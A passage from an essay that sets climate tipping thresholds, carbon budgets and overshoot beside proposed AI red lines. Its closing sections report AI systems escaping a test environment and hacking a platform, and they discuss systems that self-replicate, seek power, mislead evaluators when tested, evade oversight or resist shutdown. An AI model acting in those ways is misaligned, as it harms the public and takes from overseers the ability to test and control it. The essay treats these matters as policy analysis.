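On simplicity, they explain that the council's rule about the speed of warming disappeared because politicians and other stakeholders could not make sense of a limit on the rate of change. They think the loss is tolerable because a temperature ceiling also restrains speed. It does so only loosely, since the world could warm quickly and then stop just under the ceiling. Speed matters for some tipping elements. Armstrong McKay and colleagues note that sufficiently fast regional warming could trigger a collapse of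 carbon-rich permafrost, and that dieback of the boreal forest may also depend on the rate. Some scientists at the expert dialogue preferred a tolerable rate of change to a fixed threshold.

Schellnhuber and colleagues attribute governments' adoption of the 1.5 °C aim to politics rather than tipping risk. In their account, rich and poor countries could agree on a common strategy because the 2 °C limit was paired with the 1.5 °C aim, which was the developing world's own goal. Vulnerable countries also had a financial interest in a lower number, since passing an agreed limit could strengthen their claims for compensation.

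On this evidence, the political case for 1.5 °C rested mainly on present harm and the survival of low-lying states, with tipping as a supporting argument. But these concerns overlap. In Lima in December 2014, Trinidad and Saint Lucia asked the experts about ice-sheet loss and coral bleaching, which are local dangers as well as tipping risks. An island state has strong reason to care whether the Greenland ice sheet is stable, even if it expects storms and rising seas to harm it much sooner.

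Tipping became more prominent after the Paris Agreement. The Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on 1.5 °C, and the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* in 2018. The report concluded, with medium confidence, that instability in the Antarctic ice sheet or irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet could begin at around 1.5 to 2 °C. It projected the loss of 70–90% of coral reefs at 1.5 °C and over 99% at 2 °C. Most of its comparison between the two limits still concerned other effects, including heat, food, poverty and sea level, which it projected would be about 0.1 m lower in 2100 at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C. The ice-sheet finding supports the lower limit, but if the threshold is at around 1.5 °C, a 1.5 °C limit leaves no safety margin.

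### Measuring the margin

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence published since 2008 from past climates, observations and models. They tightened the definition of a tipping point by requiring that the change sustain itself past some level of warming. Three of the original nine elements failed this test or lacked the evidence to pass it. Arctic summer sea ice, for example, shrinks roughly in proportion to emissions, with no point beyond which the loss would continue by itself. The researchers added others, including coral reefs, permafrost and mountain glaciers, for a total of sixteen. They gave a minimum, best and maximum estimate of the threshold for each.

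The entry for Greenland required a lot of judgement. Three modelling studies put the threshold at about 1.6 °C (range 0.8–3.2 °C), 1.5 °C and 2.7 °C. Geological evidence suggests the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Another model, which couples the ice to the atmosphere, showed no threshold for total collapse, though some of the loss became irreversible at roughly 2–2.5 °C. Based on this evidence, the researchers settled on 1.5 °C, with a range of 0.8–3 °C.

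The table below subtracts each limit from the estimated threshold. A negative margin means that warming would cross the threshold before reaching the limit. The final column does the same for 1.5 °C with the bottom of each threshold range. All thresholds and timescales come from Armstrong McKay and colleagues except the coral reef threshold, which comes from the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, an international assessment led by Lenton.

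| Element | Threshold, °C (range) | Timescale, years (range) | Margin at 1.5 °C | Margin at 2 °C | Margin at 1.5 °C, bottom of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 10 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 200 (100–300) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
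| Barents Sea winter ice | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) | 25 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Labrador and Irminger Sea convection | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 (1.5–3.0) | 200 (50–1,000) | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sahel and West African monsoon | 2.8 (2.0–3.5) | 50 (10–500) | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| East Antarctic subglacial basins | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 (500–10,000) | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
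| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) | +2.5 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Permafrost, collapse | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | 50 (10–300) | +2.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Boreal forest, southern dieback | 4.0 (1.4–5.0) | 100 (50 or more) | +2.5 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Boreal forest, northern expansion | 4.0 (1.5–7.2) | 100 (40 or more) | +2.5 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 (10–100) | +4.8 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
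| East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 (5.0–10.0) | 10,000 or more | +6.0 | +5.5 | +3.5 |

A 1.5 °C limit is below the central estimate of the tipping threshold for twelve of the sixteen entries, equal to it for three, and above it for coral reefs. A 2 °C limit is below the central estimate for nine, equal to it for mountain glaciers, and above it for six, including the two ice sheets most exposed to warming. This comparison is the clearest tipping argument for preferring 1.5 °C to 2 °C, but it became available only after governments had chosen both limits.

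The estimated threshold for coral reefs was 1.5 °C in 2022, with a range of 1–2 °C. The 2025 assessment lowered the estimate to 1.2 °C and concluded that reefs were already crossing their threshold, with warming at about 1.4 °C. It also lowered the bottom of the Amazon's range to 1.5 °C where deforestation adds to the effect of warming, which would reduce the Amazon's figure in the last column to zero.

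Newer work on the ice sheets gives mixed evidence on whether 1.5 °C is low enough. In the two models that Bochow and colleagues used in 2023, Greenland lost its ice abruptly at between 1.7 and 2.3 °C of warming, which would put a 1.5 °C limit slightly below the threshold. Stokes and colleagues think a safe level for the polar ice sheets is probably closer to 1 °C and possibly lower. In West Antarctica, the line where the Thwaites glacier lifts off the seabed was about 30 km from an underwater ridge in 2022 and was retreating by about 1 km a year. At that pace it would reach the ridge in about three decades, and beyond the ridge the retreat could sustain itself.

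The largest margins are among the least reliable. Seven entries have a margin of at least 2 °C under the 1.5 °C limit, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues have low confidence in five of these thresholds, including the AMOC's. Most models show the AMOC weakening gradually, but it collapsed in three runs of one model at 1.4–1.9 °C and in two runs of another at 2.2–2.5 °C. The IPCC considers such models unrealistically stable in general, and the models leave out the fresh water from Greenland's rapid melting. The simulation by Guo and colleagues, which included a responsive ice sheet, showed no threshold. By contrast, Armstrong McKay and colleagues have high confidence in the thresholds for the two ice sheets with zero margin.

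The table also treats each element separately. Researchers quoted in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022) say that interactions between elements can lower the temperature at which individual elements begin to destabilise. That would make the true margins smaller.

### What the ranges do to the word "safe"

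The estimated range for Greenland's tipping threshold is 2.2 °C wide, more than four times the gap between the two Paris limits. Lowering the limit from 2 °C to 1.5 °C therefore makes tipping less likely, but it remains uncertain whether the ice sheet would survive.

A rough calculation shows how risky 1.5 °C of warming is. Four entries have central estimates at or below that level. Suppose each true threshold is as likely to lie above its central estimate as below it. If the thresholds are independent, the chance that 1.5 °C of warming crosses none of them is at most one in sixteen. If they all rise and fall together, it is at most one in two. These figures are only illustrative, because Armstrong McKay and colleagues do not present their estimates as even odds, but no reasonable reading of the ranges makes 1.5 °C safe for all four. The researchers conclude that even the Paris goal "is not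 safe".

"Safe" could also mean that no credible estimate puts a threshold below the limit. By that standard, 1.5 °C fails for seven entries and barely passes for three more, whose ranges start at exactly 1.5 °C. To pass for every entry, the limit would have to be 0.8 °C or less. The world had already warmed 0.85 °C by 2012, before the expert dialogue first met.

### A rule for the margin

Governments never adopted a rule for how far below a threshold to set a temperature limit. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) proposed one in *A safe operating space for humanity*, which introduced the planetary boundaries framework. They chose nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, and for each they looked for a measurable quantity and a zone of uncertainty around its threshold. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that zone.

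"A safe operating space for humanity" (2009) used the concentration of CO2 as one of its measures for the climate. It cited geological evidence that the planet was largely free of ice until CO2 fell below about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. It therefore put the danger zone at 350–550 parts per million and set the boundary at 350. The air already contained 387 parts per million when the paper was published.

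The German council had raised its limit to allow for what it didn't know, while Rockström and colleagues lowered theirs. Both choices involve a value judgement about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. A higher limit leaves future generations to bear them if the threshold turns out to be low, while a lower one asks people now to make emissions cuts that may prove larger than necessary.

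If a limit is set at the bottom of the estimated range, it can fall simply because scientists become less certain. The estimated range for the AMOC's threshold was 3.5–5.5 °C in 2008 and 1.4–8 °C in 2022, with a central value of 4 °C. The central estimate hardly changed, but a limit set this way would have dropped by 2.1 °C, mostly because of the added uncertainty. Wider uncertainty does mean a greater chance of disaster at a given temperature, so a rule that ignored it would keep the limit steady while overlooking a real increase in risk, though critics could fairly object that the cautious rule rewards ignorance with stricter policy. Experts at the dialogue made the same point about emissions, saying that greater uncertainty reduces the amount people can safely emit.

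A more practical difficulty is choosing which tipping elements the limit should protect. The range of estimated thresholds starts at 0.8 °C for Greenland, 1.0 °C for West Antarctica and 1.4 °C for the AMOC. Protecting only the AMOC would have allowed a limit close to the one in the Paris Agreement.

Johan Rockström later co-chaired the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that set out to combine safety with justice. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), Rockström, Gupta and colleagues put the safe limit at 1.5 °C to avoid a high likelihood of triggering several tipping points. This is less strict than the 2009 rule, because 1.5 °C is the central estimate of the threshold for several tipping elements and well above the bottom of their ranges.

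Their stricter limit, 1 °C, is based on harm to people. They estimated that at 1.5 °C more than 200 million people could face unprecedented average temperatures and over 500 million could be exposed to long-term sea-level rise. They judged this harm unjust, especially to the poor, and so set the just limit at 1 °C. The small island states had made a similar argument from harm in 2009. By 2023 the world had already warmed by about 1.2 °C, so the proposed limit could only be a level to return to.

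## Why a temperature limit needs an earlier limit on emissions

Nobody controls the Earth's temperature directly. It depends on the combined effect of decisions around the world, such as closing a coal plant or taxing petrol, as well as on volcanoes, the Sun and slow ocean cycles. A minister who knows only that warming must stay below 1.5 °C doesn't know how much coal the country may burn this year. For a temperature limit to constrain anyone, people have to translate it into a limit on something they control, such as emissions, and act on that limit well before warming reaches the temperature limit.

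In 1995, the German council tried to work backwards from its temperature window to permitted emissions. Climate scientists now have a simpler method that depends mostly on one coefficient.

### From tonnes to degrees

The long-term warming that CO2 causes is almost proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted, and it hardly matters when they emitted it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, uses a median estimate of 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The relation is nearly a straight line because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests absorb a shrinking share of emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

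CO2 emissions keep warming the planet until they reach net zero, when people remove as much CO2 as they emit. Halving emissions only halves the rate of warming. Each temperature limit corresponds to a roughly fixed total amount of CO2 emissions, and the part not yet emitted is the remaining carbon budget.

The coefficient makes the German council's method look generous. In the 1999 version, a world that settles at 2 °C could absorb 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 7,200 billion tonnes of CO2. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that much CO2 would bring more than 3 °C of warming. (The older model spread the emissions over several centuries, which gives the ocean more time to absorb them, so the comparison is a loose one.)

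### The budget for 1.5 °C

Forster and colleagues start from 1.24 °C, the average warming that people caused over 2016–2025. They set aside another 0.10 °C for changes in methane and other pollutants on the way to net zero. That leaves room for

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

of warming from CO2, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes is about 360 billion tonnes. But this amount counts from the middle of the decade, and people emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, and the published result, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, is 130 billion from the start of 2026.

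In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project released its latest yearly account of CO2, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. It puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes and projects global emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

The division assumes that emissions stay level and then stop overnight. If they fall to zero in a straight line instead, the world emits half as much over the same period, so the budget lasts twice as long, about seven years for 1.5 °C. The previous edition of the Global Carbon Project report also gave budgets for higher limits. The last column below gives the date by which emissions would have to reach net zero if they declined in a straight line from January 2026, starting at the 2025 level of 42.8 billion tonnes.

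| Limit | Budget from January 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years at current emissions | Straight line reaches net zero in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 170 | 4 | 2033 |
| 1.7 °C | 525 | 12 | 2050 |
| 2 °C | 1,055 | 25 | 2075 |

Each year that emissions stay level shortens the time available for the decline by two years, because a year at full emissions uses as much of the budget as two years of a steady decline do on average.

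The Paris Agreement contains no carbon budget, but it sets governments a goal of balancing greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century. That timing roughly fits the 2 °C row of the table and is far too late for the 1.5 °C row. Reaching zero in seven years at a steady rate would mean cutting emissions by about 6 billion tonnes every year. In 2026 they rose by 0.5 billion tonnes, to a record. Fossil emissions fell by a projected 0.4%, but emissions from fires and forest loss in south-east Asia more than offset the drop, most of which Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes to the oil shock that followed the Iran conflict.

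### How firm the budget is

The estimated remaining carbon budget can shift by a year's emissions or more when researchers revise their inputs. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet Forster and colleagues' estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes between annual updates. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate of human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The Global Carbon Project's estimate fell by only 20 billion tonnes while people emitted 43 billion.

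Emissions of other gases affect the carbon budget even more. Forster and colleagues assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how much countries cut methane and other pollutants. That range is wider than the whole amount left for 1.5 °C.

An even chance is also a low standard for a guardrail. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Climate Change Tracker gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which the world used up before the end of the year. Setting a budget means choosing between the middle and the cautious end of a range, as Rockström and colleagues had to do with their planetary boundaries.

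### Warming after emissions stop

The budget calculation also needs the zero-emissions commitment, which is the warming still to come from past CO2 emissions once net emissions reach zero. As the deep ocean slowly warms, it takes up less heat from the surface, which lets the surface temperature rise. Meanwhile, the ocean and land slowly absorb more CO2, which lowers its concentration in the atmosphere and cools the surface. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC judged that these two effects roughly cancel, with a central estimate for the commitment near zero and an uncertainty of about 0.2 °C either way.

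People often confuse this with the warming that would follow if the *concentration* of CO2 stopped rising. Holding the concentration steady requires continued emissions, and the temperature would keep rising for decades. After net zero, the concentration falls, so warming from CO2 should more or less stop.

This uncertainty of 0.2 °C is larger than the warming that remains before 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues leave it out of their main estimates. When they include it, along with other poorly known feedbacks, some of the carbon budgets for a high probability of staying below low temperature limits become negative. A negative budget means that the world would pass the limit even if CO2 emissions stopped today.

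Air pollution masks some of the warming from greenhouse gases. According to Forster and colleagues, these gases alone had warmed the planet by more than 1.6 °C by 2025, but other human influences, mainly small reflective particles called aerosols, offset part of that. Aerosols come largely from the same fuels as the CO2 and fall out of the air within days or weeks, so cutting CO2 emissions also reduces their cooling effect. The 0.10 °C that Forster and colleagues set aside allows for this lost cooling.

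### Power plants and institutions

The way people build and govern adds a separate delay. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, and its owners expect it to. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 over its remaining life if owners ran it as usual. That is over four times the current budget for 1.5 °C. People can avoid these emissions, unlike the ocean's response, by closing plants early and accepting the loss.

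Institutions are slow too. Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges with the cuts a temperature limit requires. Its latest path to 1.5 °C requires total greenhouse gas emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2025 levels. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that full implementation of countries' pledges would cut emissions by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Current policies lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100.

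Lenton and colleagues estimate that reaching net zero will take at least 30 years. If emissions fell in a straight line over 30 years from about 42 billion tonnes a year, they would total 630 billion tonnes. The world has emitted roughly 465 billion tonnes since the start of 2016, and 150 billion remain in the 1.5 °C budget, so the budget at the start of 2016 was about 615 billion. A 30-year decline therefore had to begin at about the time of the Paris conference to stay within 1.5 °C. For 2 °C, the same calculation gives a latest starting date of around 2036. Both dates are for an even chance of staying within the limit.

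The 630 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted during a 30-year decline in emissions cause about 0.28 °C of warming, and allowing for other pollutants raises this to nearly 0.4 °C. To stop warming at 1.5 °C, a limit based on temperature alone would have had to start the decline at about 1.1 °C.

### Warming in late 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, published its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) on 9 November 2026, the first day of the climate conference in Antalya. It puts the average global temperature for January to September at about 1.47 °C above 1850–1900. That average misses most of the effect of a strong El Niño, which has intensified since August. Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, calculates that October was 1.75 °C above pre-industrial levels and that the chance of 2026 as a whole exceeding 1.5 °C is over 99%. Both figures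 are from *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

If Copernicus is right, 2026 will be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, after 2024, but it will not count as a breach of the Paris limit. El Niño moves heat from the ocean into the air for a year or two and then fades. To exclude such swings, Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming. It reached 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade (0.2–0.4). Measured warming in 2025 was almost the same, at 1.39 °C, while in 2024 it was 0.15 °C above the human-caused level.

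At that pace, human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030. Researchers can calculate this measure for the year just ended, without the decade of waiting that the 20-year average requires. The Paris Agreement does not specify which measure to use, so governments could still argue for years about when the limit was breached.

Multiplying the coefficient by current emissions gives about 0.19 °C of warming per decade from CO2 alone. Methane, other gases and the loss of cooling particles cause most of the rest, which is one reason the temperature trend and the CO2 budget do not give exactly the same date.

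Official bodies no longer expect the world to stay below the limit. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the chance to reach 1.5 °C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning at most 0.1 °C, "has been lost". On the lowest path it now considers, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. UN offices differ in how they describe this. The heading of UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a notice from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says the 1.5 °C goal is "no longer viable". Secretary-General António Guterres said that "overshoot is not surrender", as The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports. Guterres treats 1.5 °C as a level to return to, and how much returning would help depends on what happens to the tipping elements in the meantime.

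### Passing a threshold and coming back

A slow tipping element can survive a short overshoot because it changes little before the temperature falls again. The surface of the Greenland ice sheet sinks only slightly in its first century above the threshold. If the temperature falls back while the ice sheet still has most of its height, snowfall can again keep up with melting and the ice sheet recovers.

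Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied this idea to the Paris limits. They built simple models of several tipping elements, assumed a threshold for each, and drove the models with warming that peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. An element could pass its threshold without tipping if the excess was brief compared with the element's own response time. The trade-off is the one in the rule that Sinet and colleagues state. Solved for the duration D of an excess M, that rule becomes

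D < 4 / √(σM).

The constant σ is larger for elements that respond faster. If two elements differ only in speed, and one responds a thousand times more slowly, its σ is a million times smaller and it can withstand the same excess for a thousand times as long.

That ratio differs between the Greenland ice sheet, which has an estimated timescale of 10,000 years, and a warm-water coral reef, which has one of 10 years. On UNEP's lowest path, warming stays above 1.5 °C from about 2030 to 2100. Those 70 years are less than 1% of Greenland's timescale but seven times the reef's. Returning to 1.5 °C would still leave the world too warm for the reef, because its threshold is about 1.2 °C.

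Greenland has the same problem if its threshold is at the low end of the estimates. The rule for safe overshoots applies only if warming drops back below the threshold, and a return to 1.5 °C does this only if the threshold is above 1.5 °C. It was above 1.5 °C in both models that Bochow and colleagues used, and there the ice sheet could survive. But in some of the longer overshoots, the ice sheet temporarily raised sea level by up to several metres even though it avoided permanent collapse.

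The Atlantic circulation is harder to classify. Ritchie and colleagues used it as an example of a slow element, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that it could collapse within decades. If so, a 70-year overshoot of its threshold would leave little room to avoid a collapse.

When one element tips, it can also cause others to tip. *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model* (Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2023) linked simplified versions of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon, and simulated overshoots of different heights and lengths. Temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with reaching the same final temperature without overshooting. The risk stayed low only when the overshoot was small and the temperature finally settled at or below about 1.2 °C, the level when the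 study was done, so a return to 1.5 °C would not be enough.

Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, used a similar model of the same four elements with realistic emission scenarios. They found a 45% risk of tipping by 2300 (range 23–71%) if the world follows current policies for the rest of this century, even if warming later returns below 1.5 °C. Each additional 0.1 °C of overshoot raised the risk, and did so much more steeply once peak warming exceeded 2 °C. To keep the long-term risk low, the world had to reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2100 and stay there.

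Both models reduce an ice sheet or a forest to a simple equation, and all the uncertainty in the thresholds carries over to their percentages. The percentages are better evidence for which paths are riskier than for how large any risk is. In both models, higher and longer overshoots do more harm, as the simple theory predicts.

Bringing the temperature back down also requires people to remove CO2 from the air. UNEP's lowest path requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes this century, or about 4.6 billion tonnes a year if spread evenly over 70 years. New forests now absorb roughly 1.9 billion tonnes a year, and deforestation releases twice as much. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project. By the coefficient, removing the full 320 billion tonnes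 would lower the temperature by only about 0.14 °C, so coming down from 1.7 or 1.8 °C probably also depends on cutting methane.

The coefficient is less reliable for removals than for emissions. Forster and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it, as long as the excess over the budget is small. In some models this symmetry weakens after larger excesses, so the further the world goes past the budget, the less certain it is that removing the same amount would undo the warming.

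### Counting the emissions

How well a limit on emissions works depends on how accurately emissions are counted. Researchers know fossil CO2 emissions to within about 8%, because companies and governments record how much fuel they sell and burn. Emissions from land use, such as clearing forest, are uncertain by about 70%.

Governments and scientists also count emissions and removals from land differently. For 2023, Forster and colleagues put total greenhouse gas emissions at 56.3 billion tonnes (with other gases converted to the equivalent amount of CO2), while countries' inventories add up to 45.7 billion. Most of the gap comes from forests. Trees grow faster in air with more CO2, and governments may count that extra growth on managed land as their own removals. Scientists treat it as part of the natural uptake, which the warming coefficient already includes. A country could therefore report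 net zero while still using up the carbon budget.

These disagreements are about how to count emissions, which everyone agrees are the quantity to limit. Because the link from tonnes to degrees is known, governments can foresee a breach of the temperature limit years ahead and estimate how much warming each year of delay adds. If they act too late, they may still be able to reverse part of the warming before the slowest tipping elements respond. An AI red line would give the same kind of warning only if it limited something people could measure and control, and if they knew how that quantity led to the outcome they feared.

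## What the proposed AI red lines forbid

The main proposals for AI red lines name things that most people would want to avoid, such as AI systems that copy themselves or help someone build a biological weapon. They have no unit of measurement comparable to the tonne of CO2, and none contains a figure or a test precise enough for a regulator to determine when a developer has reached the line.

Scientists and campaigners have written prohibitions, but these are not binding. Companies and governments have signed texts about testing, incident reporting and safety plans, but most of these texts contain no prohibitions.

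### Prohibitions from scientists and campaigners

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the gravest risks from AI. The signatories of their joint statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the scientists present as a partial list:

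- AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without people's approval and help. This includes creating new systems that are at least as capable.
- They should not act to increase their own power and influence unduly.
- They should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- They should not be able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
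- They should not be able to keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The red line on deception protects the tests that the other red lines depend on, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Climate scientists need no such rule, since measuring the atmosphere doesn't change it.

To enforce the lines, the scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but they gave no figures for the thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes senior Chinese officials as enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal to them, but no government signed it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global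 AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the same dialogues produced a declaration in London in 2026, which concentrates on cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control among the challenges ahead.

Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a broader campaign at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Two AI policy organisations manage it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, according to ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025). By the end of July 2026 the campaign reported more than 300 prominent figures and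 90 organisations on its own page. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed at the launch, but their chief executives did not.

CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, told reporters that the aim was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harm rather than punish violations afterwards. The campaign offers ten examples of red lines but endorses none in particular, and it leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Leaving the lines undefined probably made signatures easier to collect, much as the vagueness of "well below 2 °C" helped governments accept it.

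Six of the examples concern how people use AI. They would prohibit:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pass for human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children
- mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts.

The other four concern the systems themselves. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate themselves, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

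The campaign's example on self-replication mentions only explicit human authorisation, while the Beijing scientists wanted no system to be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. A company that told its AI systems to build their own successors would cross the Beijing line if the systems could do the work unaided. Under the campaign's version, it could argue that it complied because someone had authorised the work.

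A year later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, published on 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which convenes meetings on AI safety, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the signatories want governments to turn those into one common threshold that independent experts verify. The statement does not propose a value for this threshold. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

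One signatory was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), also asks countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

Trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations have endorsed a stricter demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They want a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also oppose any design that lets a system replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, according to the text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*.

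### What companies and governments have signed

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made voluntary promises about their most capable models. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protections, and to check whether its systems had reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a system if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. This last promise is the closest any of the signed texts comes to a red line, and it has the if-then form that the Carnegie Endowment describes. The companies agreed that it should be possible to tell when a system has breached a threshold, but each chooses its own thresholds and tests.

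Four more companies, two of them Chinese, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). All were supposed to publish their safety plans by that month. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had published nothing, including Zhipu and the French developer Mistral AI.

The day after the companies' announcement in Seoul, the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of a severe risk. One is a system that meaningfully helps non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and the other is a system that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating itself. Ministers planned to discuss proposals at the next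 summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the columnist Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, found almost nothing about safety in that summit's final statement. Sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

Governments returned to the subject after a series of incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway joined other governments in publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement had 22 signatures that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Three days later, AI Safety Connect counted more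 than 27 heads of state and government as signatories.

The leaders want mandatory testing with independent evaluators before companies release a model, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't specify the capabilities or how to measure them, and crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting. The time people need to react, which Lenton and colleagues call τ, would then include the time governments take to meet and agree on a response, so the threshold would have to come earlier than one that stops the work automatically.

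President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both count six governments and ten companies. The three extra governments on the Dutch list are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which all took part in the meeting, so the list may have counted participants as signatories.

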